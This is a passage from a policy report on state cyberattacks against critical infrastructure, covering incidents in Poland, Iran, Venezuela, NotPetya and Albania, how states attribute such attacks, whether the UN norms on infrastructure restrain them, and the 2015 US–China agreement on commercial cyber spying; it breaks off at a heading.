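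At the large heat and power plant, security software blocked a program designed to destroy data. But the attackers stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system at a smaller plant serving 50,000 residents, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). Investigators did not describe this attack publicly until August 2026. The operators responded quickly, which limited the damage to a short outage, and homes kept their heating.

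In July 2026 Britain and the EU attributed the Polish attacks to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. CERT Polska had found that the attackers' servers and routers overlapped with those of a group known for its interest in energy companies. It also found loose similarities to Sandworm's tools, but too few to say whether Sandworm took part. The technical evidence therefore also points to Russia, but outsiders cannot check the intelligence that led the governments to name Centre 16.

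The governments' account of the danger is less convincing. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* puts the number of people who could have lost electricity at 500,000, which is close to the number of heat customers at the large plant. CERT Polska found that losing all 30 wind and solar farms would not have destabilised the grid. The Record, a cyber security news site, reported that a Polish minister nonetheless spoke of coming "very close" to a blackout. CERT Polska's finding about the farms deserves more weight because its investigators examined the equipment, but it does not show what a successful attack on the heat and power plants would have done.

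Other attacks caused smaller but more visible damage. Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems to sabotage factories* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation into attacks on Western water facilities, factories and food companies that burst pipes, spoiled food and started fires. The hackers' links to Moscow do not by themselves show that the Russian state ordered each attack.

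Iranian operations in the United States followed a similar pattern. Six American agencies reported in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) that hackers had disrupted small industrial computers at water, energy and local government organisations since at least March. The hackers tampered with the machines' project files and changed the data on operators' screens. Some victims had their operations interrupted and lost money, but the agencies did not say how many. The agencies linked the hackers to Iran partly through work with victims, and they published the internet addresses the hackers used. Their July update added equipment made by Schneider Electric and Siemens to the list of targets.

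*The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, names CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, as the suspected attacker. The agencies were more cautious and only compared the attacks with the group's 2023 campaign, which had compromised at least 75 devices. CSIS also notes that CyberAv3ngers habitually exaggerates its achievements.

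Israel is suspected of sponsoring Predatory Sparrow, a group that presents itself as independent hackers. Many private experts connect the group with the Israeli government, but the public evidence is weaker than in the Polish case. During the war of June 2025, the group claimed attacks on Bank Sepah, a state bank, and Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The Record's *Pro-Israel hackers claim breach of Iranian bank amid military escalation* reports that customers had trouble with accounts, withdrawals and cards, and Iran International later found cash machines and online services still largely out of action. Ynetnews' *'Predatory Sparrow' hacktivists strike again, targeting Iran’s financial systems* reports that the group had also claimed an attack in December 2023 that put about 70 per cent of Iran's petrol stations out of service.

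The United States came unusually close to acknowledging an attack on a power grid after its forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. President Trump said that "a certain expertise" had turned off the lights in Caracas. According to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*, unnamed officials then told the New York Times that hackers had cut the power and restored it within minutes. Some areas near a military base stayed dark for up to 36 hours, or up to three days according to SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro’s capture substantiated*.

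Hacking was probably not the only cause of the 2026 blackout. Venezuela's energy minister shared a video of physical damage to power facilities, and RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* discusses the possible use of graphite bombs, which short-circuit electrical equipment. The grid was also in poor repair. Most experts attributed a huge blackout in 2019 to a fire and years of neglect, though Maduro had blamed an American cyber attack. The officials' account makes an American cyber operation likely in 2026, but it does not establish how much of the blackout the operation caused.

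Eight weeks later, American and Israeli forces attacked Iran. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command had helped disrupt Iranian communications and sensors (The Record, *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*). Caine did not identify the networks, so outsiders cannot judge how much the operation affected civilians.

### Which operations broke the norm

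Norm (f), on damage to critical infrastructure, covers only intentional acts that also violate international law, so an operation can harm infrastructure without breaching the norm.

| Operation | Covered by norm (f)? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's grid, 2015 and 2016 | Very probably | The attackers deliberately cut a civilian service, with no public sign of a lawful military purpose |
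| Viasat, 2022 | Uncertain | Ukraine's forces used the network, and the attackers may not have intended the effects in Germany |
| Volt Typhoon | No, on present evidence | The group gained access but caused no known damage or interruption |
| Iranian banks, 2025 | Uncertain | Israel's role is unproven, and lawyers could dispute whether a bank financing the armed forces was a lawful target |
| Polish energy sites, 2025 | Very probably | The attackers deliberately damaged equipment in a country with which Russia was not at war |
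| Caracas, 2026 | Uncertain | The answer depends on the legality of the American operation and the part hacking played |
| American industrial controllers, 2026 | Probably, in some cases | War does not make ordinary civilian water systems lawful targets, but the effect on services is unclear |

The Polish attack falls under the norm even though the power stayed on, because the norm covers damage to infrastructure as well as interruption of its services. The European Union's statement *Cyber / Russia*, which blamed Centre 16 for the attack, also called on Russia to follow the UN norms. The norms gave the EU an agreed text to cite, but the statement came seven months after the attackers had destroyed the equipment.

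Volt Typhoon is harder to address under the norm because hidden access can quickly turn into sabotage. At the large Polish plant, investigators found reconnaissance and password theft between March and July 2025 but could not prove that the same people returned in December. *Russian hackers teamed up to wipe data at Ukrainian grain firm* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a faster case, in which an espionage group entered the company's network in July 2025 and apparently passed its access to Sandworm, which destroyed data there in September. A rule that applies only once damage begins gives the victim no ground for complaint during the months when it could still remove the intruder.

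### Interface's seven red flags

The norm is also of little use to an officer planning an operation. Interface gives the example of Germany, where the law designates only some hospitals as critical infrastructure. An attacker who followed the norm and German law to the letter might conclude that a smaller hospital was not protected, even though an attack could kill patients. Many countries do not publish a list of what they consider critical. Military guidance is more detailed, but Interface estimates that a US Air Force planner would need roughly 300 pages of it for a NATO operation.

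Interface therefore proposes seven "red flags" for operations outside armed conflict, drawing on interviews and a survey within a working group of 38 practitioners and researchers. In its view, the victim should respond firmly when an operation does any of the following:

- causes injury or death
- spreads fear or distress widely among the public
- interferes in a country's political processes
- causes physical destruction or major disruption
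- gains access to civilian infrastructure for later disruption
- prepares a future battlefield, for example by tampering with air defences
- escapes its operators' control, as the self-spreading malware NotPetya did in 2017

These criteria would close two of the gaps in norm (f). Injury or death would count regardless of the attacker's intent, so planners would have to consider whether attacking a substation would cut power to a hospital. Pre-positioning would count even before it caused damage. Interface suggests identifying it by the type of target and the intruder's tools, such as programs written for industrial controls or designed to activate on many systems at once.

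A test based on an intruder's tools would not help much against Volt Typhoon, which brought few of its own. Defenders would have to infer the group's purpose from its targets, and an intelligence service could usually reply that it was only spying. Interface would treat access to an electricity grid as irresponsible even if the intruder was only spying, which makes the rule easier to apply but forbids some espionage that states now tolerate.

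Governments would also have to accept the criteria when they themselves have access to a rival's infrastructure. Interface's list of offending operations includes Stuxnet and the malware in Russia's grid, so it covers Western operations as well as those of the West's rivals. Interface hopes that consistent responses to violations will gradually make the red flags politically binding. A government that wants to keep its access to a rival's grid has an obvious reason not to help make them binding.

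### What the incident counts can show

A handful of famous cases cannot show whether attacks became more common after 2015. Researchers have built several datasets that might, but they count different things. The Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset records incidents between pairs of rival states. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* announced its second version, which covers 2000 to 2020. The dataset therefore includes many years before the norms but only five after them, and it omits the Viasat attack and everything since.

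The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) covers a wider range of attackers and victims. It normally includes an incident only if it affected the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system (EuRepoC, 2023), so the theft of a ministry's emails counts as well as an attack that causes a blackout. Its *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* contains 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024.

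Its earlier editions show how much such totals depend on the people collecting them. The April 2023 edition contained 1,643 incidents, an average of about 70 for each year since 2000, and the May 2024 edition contained 2,889. If all the additional incidents had happened between the two editions, that year would have had about seventeen times the earlier average. It is much more likely that researchers also added older cases or searched more widely. Comparing the years before and after 2015 therefore requires using a single edition, and even then the recent years may have better coverage.

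The University of Maryland's *SMICI Codebook v1.3.1* (2023) has the most relevant coding rules for norm (f). Its dataset includes only attacks that began in cyberspace, targeted critical infrastructure and disrupted physical processes or operations. It would therefore leave out Volt Typhoon, as the norm does. If the number of recorded attacks fell, states could have become more restrained, or they could have moved from disruption to hidden preparation.

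Another Maryland project, the Cyber Events Database, covers a broader range of attacks and changed its main sources in 2026. Harry, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cyber Events Database Codebook* that it now uses GDELT, a service that monitors news in more than 60 languages. This should reduce its bias towards some countries, but a rise in recorded events after the switch would be weak evidence of a change in attackers' behaviour.

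Better detection can even make a fall in operations look like a rise. Suppose states carry out 100 operations in one period and researchers learn of 20 per cent of them. In the next period states carry out only 60, but researchers learn of half. The recorded total rises from 20 to 30 while the real number falls by 40 per cent. Secrecy can lower the recorded total, as when the attack on the second Polish plant was not public for seven months.

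All these projects rely on public information, which is uneven between countries. American agencies and security companies publish many reports on intrusions by Russia, China and Iran. The US government rarely announces its own operations, and accusations by the Venezuelan or Iranian government may be false or impossible to check. The data therefore probably undercount operations by the United States and its partners, though nobody knows by how much.

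Large blackouts are harder to hide than stolen files, so counts of severe attacks should be more complete. Those counts have remained small. When Interface published its study in December 2025, it knew of no state-backed operation publicly and directly linked to an injury or death. But attackers destroyed equipment both before and after 2015, and the first publicly confirmed blackout caused by a cyberattack came on the same day as the General Assembly's resolution. There are too few cases to establish a trend in either direction, so the public record does not show that the 2015 promise reduced attacks on infrastructure.

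### Why destructive attacks stayed rare

No state is publicly known to have carried out a cyber attack that blacked out a country for weeks, though officials and security experts warned of one for years. Mazarr and colleagues thought emerging norms might partly explain this. States could also have feared retaliation, found the work too difficult, or preferred to use their access for spying.

War helps separate these explanations, because a state already under bombardment has less reason to fear that a cyber attack will start a fight. Iran's cyber operations in 2026 nevertheless remained small and fairly simple. CSIS attributes this partly to the loss of internet connections and cyber commanders, and partly to the greater speed and force of physical weapons. The June 2025 war had not brought frequent destructive cyber attacks either, according to CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations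 in the U.S.-Iran Conflict*.

Russia's war in Ukraine supports the same explanation. In December 2026, Russian strikes were causing long power cuts in Kyiv. Pro-Russian hackers defaced the website that residents used to follow the outages (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*). RUSI's essay on Venezuela argues that, in general, bombing infrastructure gives a commander more certainty than hacking it. Cyber attacks take long preparation, and their effects are hard to scale and control.

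Hackers who want to act faster or cause more damage tend to lose control, and those who keep control usually give up speed or force. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer calls this a "subversive trilemma". The attack in Poland illustrates part of the problem, since it destroyed equipment at dozens of sites but did not interrupt generation at the wind and solar farms.

Many small targets are easy to attack. The Polish farms used default passwords, and American utilities left industrial computers open to the internet. Difficulty therefore does not fully explain why the public record contains no more local disruption than it does, since attackers with modest skills could have caused more. It is still difficult to cause a large, lasting outage that begins when the attacker wants and stays within the intended limits.

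Fear of escalation explains Russia's choice of victims better than respect for the UN norm does. Russian hackers caused blackouts in Ukraine, which Russia had already invaded in 2014, but for ten years no equivalent was publicly confirmed in a NATO country. The norm protects Ukraine and Poland equally, so respect for it would not explain the difference. Interface found that cyber operators rarely try to comply fully with norms but do weigh political consequences and the risk of retaliation. The Polish attack suggests that fear of escalation does not always deter Russia, or that Moscow expected a mild response.

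The risk of escalation can also encourage cyber attacks, because leaders sometimes choose them to avoid using greater force. In 2019 Trump called off a direct strike on Iranian targets, and US Cyber Command reportedly attacked Iranian intelligence systems instead. Interface describes such operations as "pressure relief". The risk of war may therefore discourage attacks on a power grid while encouraging less dangerous cyber attacks.

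Spying gives governments another reason to leave systems running. Matishak (2026) reports in *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro* that the CIA's deputy director, in a speech, credited cyber espionage with the "flawless intelligence picture" that led American forces to Maduro. An intruder who shuts down a network alerts its owner and may lose that source for good. This explains well why governments hold back from disrupting telephone networks and ministries, but it explains less well why they would spare a small water company, which has few secrets.

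Access to the water company may be more valuable if the attacker saves it for a war. Uren (2026) argues in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* that cyber operations are very useful only briefly once fighting starts. The timing of the Viasat attack and the American operations in Venezuela and Iran fits this argument. Peacetime may therefore be quiet partly because attackers are waiting, so the quiet gives little reassurance about what would happen in a conflict over Taiwan.

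The difficulty of attacks and the usefulness of hidden access seem to explain most of the record, and fear of retaliation seems to explain much of the difference between Ukraine and NATO countries. No documented case needs the norm to explain it. The norm could still have influenced secret decisions, but only internal records would reveal that. If an attacker had the means and a reason to strike a weak country that could not retaliate, but held back, that would be indirect evidence that the norm had an effect.

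Cheaper and more capable tools could test the technical explanation, which is that attackers held back mainly because such attacks are difficult. CSIS warns that advanced AI models such as Mythos could make poorly protected infrastructure even more vulnerable if hostile states or criminals obtained them. A sharp rise in peacetime sabotage as such tools spread, with no change in the expected punishment, would suggest that the technical explanation is right. Without such a rise, fear of retaliation or respect for a norm would become a more plausible explanation.

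An intruder about to lose hidden access to a network no longer has a reason to preserve it, and so has less reason to refrain from sabotage. American agencies exposed Volt Typhoon and removed it from some networks, and no sabotage in response was publicly reported. This suggests that something besides the value of access restrained the group, though it may also have wanted to protect access that nobody had discovered.

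## How breaches were attributed and answered

Any force the UN norms have depends on what governments do after a breach is discovered. The public response to NotPetya, which the White House called the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history, took more than three years.

### NotPetya

The NotPetya attack began in Ukraine on 27 June 2017. Hackers had hidden malware in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used to file their taxes, and it then spread between computers by itself. Like ransomware, it encrypted victims' files and demanded money for the key, but nobody could reverse the encryption, and a week later the attackers had collected only about $10,000. CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in the legal toolkit of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, concludes that the ransom demand was most likely a cover and that the main aim was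 to hurt Ukraine's economy. The malware knocked out radiation monitoring at Chernobyl and reached multinational companies through their internal networks. Estimated worldwide losses exceed $10 billion.

Some people suspected Russia of the NotPetya attack at once, but governments took seven months to accuse it formally, as Kerner (2018) noted in *U.S. Formally Accuses Russia of Launching NotPetya Ransomware Attack*. On 15 February 2018 the British government announced that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible. The United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Denmark and several other countries made the same accusation at about the same time. Governments had rarely been willing to accuse another state together and in public, and the Carnegie Endowment (2018) called this a significant shift.

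The White House statement, which The Cipher Brief reprinted, was four sentences long and did not mention the UN norms or international law. It promised "international consequences", but the other governments' statements did not, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2018). The Washington Times (2018) reported that the Kremlin "categorically" denied the allegations.

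In March 2018 the US Treasury cited NotPetya when it sanctioned Russia's GRU, which the United States had already sanctioned in 2016. The EU sanctioned one of the GRU's units in July 2020, the first time it used its cyber sanctions. That October, American prosecutors charged six GRU officers over NotPetya in an indictment that also covered the Ukrainian blackouts. Russia is unlikely ever to hand them over for trial, according to ASIS International's *US Charges Russians for Most Destructive Cyberattack in History*.

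### Albania breaks off relations

Albania responded faster and went further when Iran attacked its government in 2022. The hackers had entered the government's networks about 14 months earlier, according to FBI and CISA's *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania* (2022). They copied official email for about a year, and in May and June 2022 they explored the networks and collected passwords. In July they encrypted computers and left a message attacking the Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an exiled Iranian opposition group with thousands of members in Albania. When defenders began to respond, the hackers switched to a program that destroys data. They called themselves Homeland Justice, claimed credit on their website and ran a poll on which stolen documents to release.

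On 7 September, less than eight weeks after the attack, Prime Minister Edi Rama broke off diplomatic relations with Iran. He blamed Iran "without a shadow of doubt" and gave its embassy staff 24 hours to leave, according to The Record's *US sanctions Iran intelligence agency over Albania cyberattack*. Çibuku (2026) notes in *Albania joins the US in designating Iran a "state sponsor of terrorism"* that no country had cut diplomatic ties over a cyberattack before.

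The United States publicly blamed Iran on the same day and accused it of disregarding norm (f), which prohibits damaging critical infrastructure (White House, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on Iran’s Cyberattack Against Albania*, 2022). It added that Albania regarded the affected networks as critical, which mattered because each state decides for itself which systems the norm covers. Two days later the Treasury sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry and its minister. The sanctions added little, since the Treasury had already acted against the ministry under three earlier orders (Orrick, *OFAC sanctions Iran’s MOIS over cyber activities*, 2022).

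Iran denied the attack. Its spokesperson also condemned any use of cyberspace to attack other countries' infrastructure, according to Crisis Group. That same month, soon after Albania had blamed Iran and cut ties, Iranian hackers attacked Albania again with similar methods and malware. They hit the system that records travellers, so border officers had to register people and vehicles by hand while long queues formed, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *Iranian Cyber-Attacks on Albania*.

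The attacks have continued. Homeland Justice claimed one that took down the capital's website and other city services, according to The Record's *Iran-linked cyberattack reportedly disrupts public services in Albania’s capital*. In March 2026 it claimed another, which interrupted the Albanian parliament's email. Antoniuk reported in *Iran-linked hackers claim cyberattack on Albania’s parliament email systems* that the group called this retaliation for Albania's support of the MEK. About a week later, the parliament declared Iran a state sponsor of terrorism.

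Albania's response was severe by diplomatic standards, but Iran lost little more than an embassy in a country with which it already had tense relations. Albania still hosts the MEK, so Iran's apparent motive remains.

### From a machine to a government

Before a government can accuse anyone, investigators must work out which machine the attack came from, who was operating it and who was ultimately responsible. Eichensehr, a law professor, explains that each answer gives clues to the next. The clues aren't conclusive, because attackers use other people's computers and plant false evidence that points to another country. The work also takes time and access to the victim's systems. American officials spent weeks in Albania alongside private companies before the White House named Iran.

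Even then, some details may remain in dispute. Researchers and Western officials had linked Homeland Justice to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but the US Justice Department attributes its website to the intelligence ministry, a separate organisation. Either attribution is enough for a diplomatic protest to Iran, but sanctions and criminal charges require identifying the right agency, and sometimes the right people.

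Secret intelligence can settle who was responsible when technical traces do not, especially if a spy agency has access to the attackers' network. Publishing that intelligence may reveal the access and cause the agency to lose it. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) gives this as one reason governments stay silent. If a government makes an accusation but keeps the evidence secret, the accusation is easier to doubt.

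Publicly blaming another country for a cyberattack is a political decision. A government loses credibility if it is wrong, and even a correct accusation may provoke retaliation. An accusation also puts the government under pressure to do something more, which Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) gives as a reason why such statements from the White House used to be rare. Victims may also prefer silence. Some insurance policies exclude state-backed cyber operations, so an official accusation can affect whether a company's insurer pays.

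Several governments now have a formal procedure for weighing all this. Estonia set up an interagency working group in 2019. Australia and Germany have confirmed that they have a process but disclosed little about how it works.

A joint accusation carries more weight than one government's alone and can lower the risk of retaliation. But each additional partner slows the process. The partners need to see at least some of the intelligence, which limits the group to countries that trust each other, and smaller states may be unable to check what they are shown. In the EU, a joint attribution requires the consent of all 27 members.

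A government that does not want to accuse another state publicly can summon that state's ambassador or complain privately. It can also say only part of what it knows. EU Cyber Direct's *Charting of national attribution policies* gives the example of Finland's security service, which named the hacking group APT31 but not China when it described an espionage operation against the Finnish parliament. Some of this vagueness is deliberate. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* explains that a government that announces exactly what it won't tolerate also tells attackers how far they can go.

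Small states may have fewer alternatives to public attribution. Bogićević (2026) compares Serbia, Albania and Montenegro and observes that countries with little ability to retaliate often make public attribution a key part of their response.

### Who accuses whom

*Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* (2024) uses the EuRepoC incident database to trace official accusations from 2000 to 2023, with Albania as a case study. Its exploratory trend analysis can show how governments' use of accusations developed, but it was not designed to test whether the accused changed their behaviour.

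In August 2023 EuRepoC listed 259 incidents that a government body in the victim's country had attributed, according to Rupp and Paulus. That was very roughly 9 to 16 per cent of the incidents in the database, depending on which edition's total is used. The share of all operations, including secret ones, must be lower. EuRepoC's *Cyber Conflict Briefing 2023 Cyber Activity Balance* (2024) reports 895 new operations for 2023, far too many for ministers to answer one by one.

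In EuRepoC's data, which cover private companies as well as governments, American organisations make the most attributions, and most attributions are to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. Organisations in Slovakia make the most attributions in the EU because a large cyber security company is based there. Most attributions come within four months of the start of an incident, but some take more than four years.

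Rupp and Paulus collected 164 official accusations by four countries: 109 by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and 6 by Japan. The first was the American indictment of five Chinese officers in 2014. All four countries are Western and already attributed breaches often, so the sample provides little evidence about practice elsewhere.

Only 25 of the 164 accusations were coordinated with other countries, though coordination became more common over time. The first coordinated accusation was in December 2017, when Australia, Japan and the United States blamed North Korea for the WannaCry ransomware. Those three countries and Germany all attributed the same operation only once, in July 2021, when they blamed Chinese hackers for breaking into Microsoft's Exchange email software. Germany did so through an EU statement.

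References to the UN norms increased from 2018, but they were mostly general. Only one of the 164 accusations, the American statement on Albania, identified a particular norm that the accused had broken. The EU came close in three declarations, which described conduct as contrary to the norms without naming which one. None of the accusations identified a specific violation of international law.

This is partly because many of the operations were espionage, which the norms largely do not cover. Governments may also avoid naming a rule to keep their own options open. They were more specific about the theft of trade secrets. Australia, Japan and the United States reminded China of a G20 commitment on that subject, and Australia also cited a promise that China had made to it directly. Governments can more easily cite a promise that clearly covers what happened.

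### What the accused did next

Accusations, expulsions, sanctions and criminal charges have not stopped the two best-documented offenders.

| Response | The target's later conduct |
|---|---|
| The United States expelled 35 Russian diplomats over election interference, December 2016 | The GRU launched NotPetya six months later |
| Western governments jointly blamed Russia for NotPetya, February 2018 | The GRU attacked Georgian websites in October 2019 |
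| The EU sanctioned the GRU unit known as Sandworm in July 2020, and the United States charged six of its officers that October | Sandworm was still destroying data in Ukraine in September 2025 |
| Albania broke off relations with Iran, September 2022 | Iranian hackers attacked again that month, and a group linked to Iran claimed further attacks in 2025 and 2026 |

The Georgian case is the clearest evidence that joint statements don't stop attacks. Governments had already named the GRU when it attacked Georgia, and the indictment over NotPetya covers those attacks too. Fifteen governments then blamed Russia again in February 2020.

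Nobody knows what the GRU would have done without the responses, so these sequences do not rule out an effect. No publicly known Russian operation since 2017 has caused losses on the scale of NotPetya. Fear of another joint accusation could have made Russia more careful, but it had other reasons to avoid malware that spreads out of control, including the damage NotPetya did to Russian companies.

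The EU's Cyber Diplomacy Toolbox, a set of diplomatic measures adopted in 2017, includes sanctions that can freeze assets and ban travel. An intelligence officer who keeps no money in Europe and does not travel there loses little from them. The sanctions apply only to people and organisations, and member states deliberately do not treat them as a formal accusation against the state behind an attack. EuRepoC's *Right Thoughts Right Words Right Actions* (2024) traces how the EU applied the toolbox over six years but does not assess whether the measures worked. *The Attribution Dividend*, from the German foreign policy institute SWP, argues that wider confrontations with the main offenders have largely exhausted sanctions as a tool.

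Indictments rarely lead to a trial, but the detail in a public accusation can do damage. In 2018 the Dutch government published a detailed account of how GRU officers had tried to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. According to *From Blurred Lines to Red Lines* (Faesen, Sweijs and colleagues, 2020), that account and earlier British disclosures led to the exposure of more than 300 GRU officers. This is a more practical loss for a spy agency than a diplomatic rebuke. Faesen and colleagues also warn that publishing so much detail may encourage the accused to demand the same standard of proof every time.

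Governments can also act against the attackers' systems. In March 2026, more than three and a half years after the attacks on Albania, the Justice Department seized four websites that it attributed to Iran's intelligence ministry, including one that Homeland Justice had used to claim those attacks. Losing a website makes it harder for hackers to publicise stolen documents, but it does not remove them from anyone's network, and they can set up another site.

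More aggressive responses could weaken the norms they are meant to defend. Faesen and colleagues examined cases in which a victim responds by gaining hidden access to the other side's critical infrastructure. They warn that this could establish a norm of "mutual hostage-taking", in which each side accepts that the other can disrupt its power or water.

SWP prefers measures that make attacks harder and more expensive. Governments can share forensic findings, help victims recover and publish technical details that let other organisations find the same intruders. Attackers then have to replace the tools and servers that defenders have learned to recognise. They have to do this whether or not they care about their reputation.

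### Condemnation without much cost

The strongest claims for public attribution concern its effect over many years. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* argues that each accusation signals disapproval and that repeated accusations can gradually create a shared practice. *Cyberwarfare norms and the attribution imperative* makes a similar case using the war in Ukraine, and describes "norms on the ground" that could develop even while the UN negotiations are stuck. According to Axios' *Why Albania’s cyberattacks matter to the U.S* (2022), a senior White House official also saw the response to the cyberattack on Albania as a way to build norms over time.

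Critics think that accusing a state without penalizing it may do harm. The Cipher Brief warned after the NotPetya statements that words alone could encourage Russia and others to attack again. A day earlier, John Chipman, then head of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, had complained that the West still had no effective response to Russia (Daily Sabah, 2018). CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* concluded from the years since 2015 that agreement on norms is not enough. Under the deterrence condition, public attribution adds little to the expected loss from a breach if a response remains unlikely or mild.

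If repeated condemnation were creating a norm, accused governments should at least stop defending the conduct. There is some sign of this, since Russia and Iran denied their attacks rather than claiming a right to carry them out, and Iran even endorsed the principle it had broken. But denial is easy, and the second attack on Albania followed within days. The accusers would also need to make clear which rule they were enforcing, and they identified a norm in only one of the 164 cases. *The Cyber Normative Power of the Factual* (Paulus, Rupp and Herpig, 2025) found some convergence in how the four countries make accusations, but also significant differences.

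The critics are right that condemnation has not visibly restrained the main offenders so far. Their further claim, that weak responses invite more attacks, is harder to establish. Russia was at war with Ukraine, and Iran wanted to punish Albania for hosting the MEK, so both had reasons to continue however their victims responded. If the victims had stayed silent, the attackers would have faced no penalty either.

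The practice has spread to the countries it mostly targeted. China used to raise complaints privately at diplomatic meetings but began making public attributions in 2020. In 2022 it accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of hacking a university that does military research. In 2023 Russia's security service accused the NSA of compromising thousands of Apple phones to spy on diplomats. In April 2025 police in the Chinese city of Harbin put three alleged NSA employees on a wanted list over attacks on the Asian Winter Games, much as American prosecutors had done with Chinese officers. Faesen and colleagues had warned in 2020 that indictments might lead Russia and China to use law enforcement politically in return.

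China has started making public accusations of its own, which suggests that it accepts the method, at least when it is the accuser. But the two sides' accusations are no easier to compare. When NATO countries blamed China for the Exchange intrusions, a Chinese spokesperson replied that the technical details did not amount to "a complete chain of evidence" (quoted in Kuehn 2023, *Whodunit in CyberSpace*). Kuehn partly agrees, because governments generally do not publish their evidence. A country outside the dispute may therefore see only two rivals accusing each other and be unable to check either claim.

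American and Chinese researchers have tried to narrow this gap. In their joint study *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution*, Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that the two countries' different understandings of attribution were increasingly damaging their relations. In December 2025, a group of Chinese and European experts went further in GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, recommending stronger standards of evidence and urging states not to attribute operations publicly without enough support.

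The Western coalitions that publicly attribute breaches have grown. In May 2025 Czechia blamed China for a long intrusion into its foreign ministry's network and cited the UN norms, and the EU and NATO expressed support. That August agencies from thirteen countries, including Germany, Japan and Italy, published a joint warning about Chinese hackers in telecommunications networks and named three Chinese companies that they said had helped the hackers. Nearly all the countries in these coalitions are allies or close partners of the United States, so the statements are weak evidence of a global norm.

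Public attributions have not become consistently faster either. Britain and the EU blamed Russia's FSB in July 2026 for the attack on Polish energy sites the previous December, a delay nearly as long as the one after NotPetya. This time they announced sanctions along with the accusation.

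## The 2015 US–China agreement on commercial cyber spying

On 25 September 2015, three months before the General Assembly endorsed the eleven UN norms, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced a much narrower promise in Washington. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information, to give its own companies a competitive advantage. A security company had been tracking Chinese intrusions since early 2013, so monthly figures exist from before and after the promise.

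### Theft for companies and spying for the state

Whether a theft breaks the promise depends on its purpose. An intelligence agency that copies the designs of a foreign fighter aircraft keeps the promise if it gives them to its own air force to learn how to shoot the aircraft down, but breaks it if it gives them to a domestic manufacturer that wants to win export orders. The United States already drew this distinction. In *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, a briefing for Congress, Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015) judged that China appeared to accept it for the first time.

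The agreement required much more of China than of the United States. Obama told reporters that the US government did not spy for commercial gain (White House, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). If so, the United States had nothing to change, while China had to end a practice that American officials considered rampant. Downs and colleagues would call the promise deep for China and shallow for the United States. China could still agree without admitting anything, because it had always denied such spying.

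In a speech in Seattle three days earlier, Xi had promised more broadly that the Chinese government would not support commercial theft by anyone. But according to Obama, Xi also said he could not guarantee the behaviour of every one of China's 1.3 billion people. When Chinese hackers stole for themselves or for a private company, the agreed text made the government responsible only if officials knowingly supported them.

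The other cyber commitments were mostly promises to act. Each government would answer the other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations and report back on the results. Ministers would hold a dialogue before the end of 2015 and twice a year after that. The US Attorney General and Secretary of Homeland Security would lead the American side, and China's police, state security and justice ministries would also take part. A hotline would deal with urgent disputes. Ministers would use the dialogue to review how quickly and how well each side answered requests, but nobody was assigned to check whether either government was still stealing trade secrets.

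The leaders of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, then endorsed the same rule in slightly different words. Their communiqué, which RUSI quotes, is stricter than the bilateral text in that it omits the word "knowingly". But it says what countries "should" do, while Obama and Xi had said what their governments would do.

### The pressure before the summit

American pressure had been building since February 2013, when the security company Mandiant published evidence that a Chinese military unit had been stealing from companies for years. China called such accusations irresponsible. Obama planned to raise the subject when he met Xi that June, but Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance weakened Washington's position.

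On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking six American organisations in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries. These were its first charges against a foreign state's personnel for this kind of theft. In August it charged a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, over stolen designs for Boeing and Lockheed military aircraft. Su pleaded guilty in March 2016. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) lists the Su case among the American actions against economic espionage, although fighter designs also have obvious military value.

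The United States then threatened sanctions. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the property of anyone responsible for or complicit in serious cyber theft for commercial gain, and barred such people from the country. Newspapers reported in late August that officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies and individuals. Xi's envoy Meng Jianzhu spent 9 to 12 September in Washington discussing cyber security, according to the White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting with Secretary of the Central Political* (2015). On 16 September, a week before Xi's state visit, Obama called the thefts an act of aggression and warned of countermeasures.

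China apparently made at least one concession before the summit. Rollins and colleagues cite press reports that it arrested a handful of hackers at American urging. The United States had sanctioned nobody under the order by mid-October, but Obama had said at the news conference that sanctions could still apply to past as well as future thefts, and that the question was whether actions would follow the words.

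### FireEye's count

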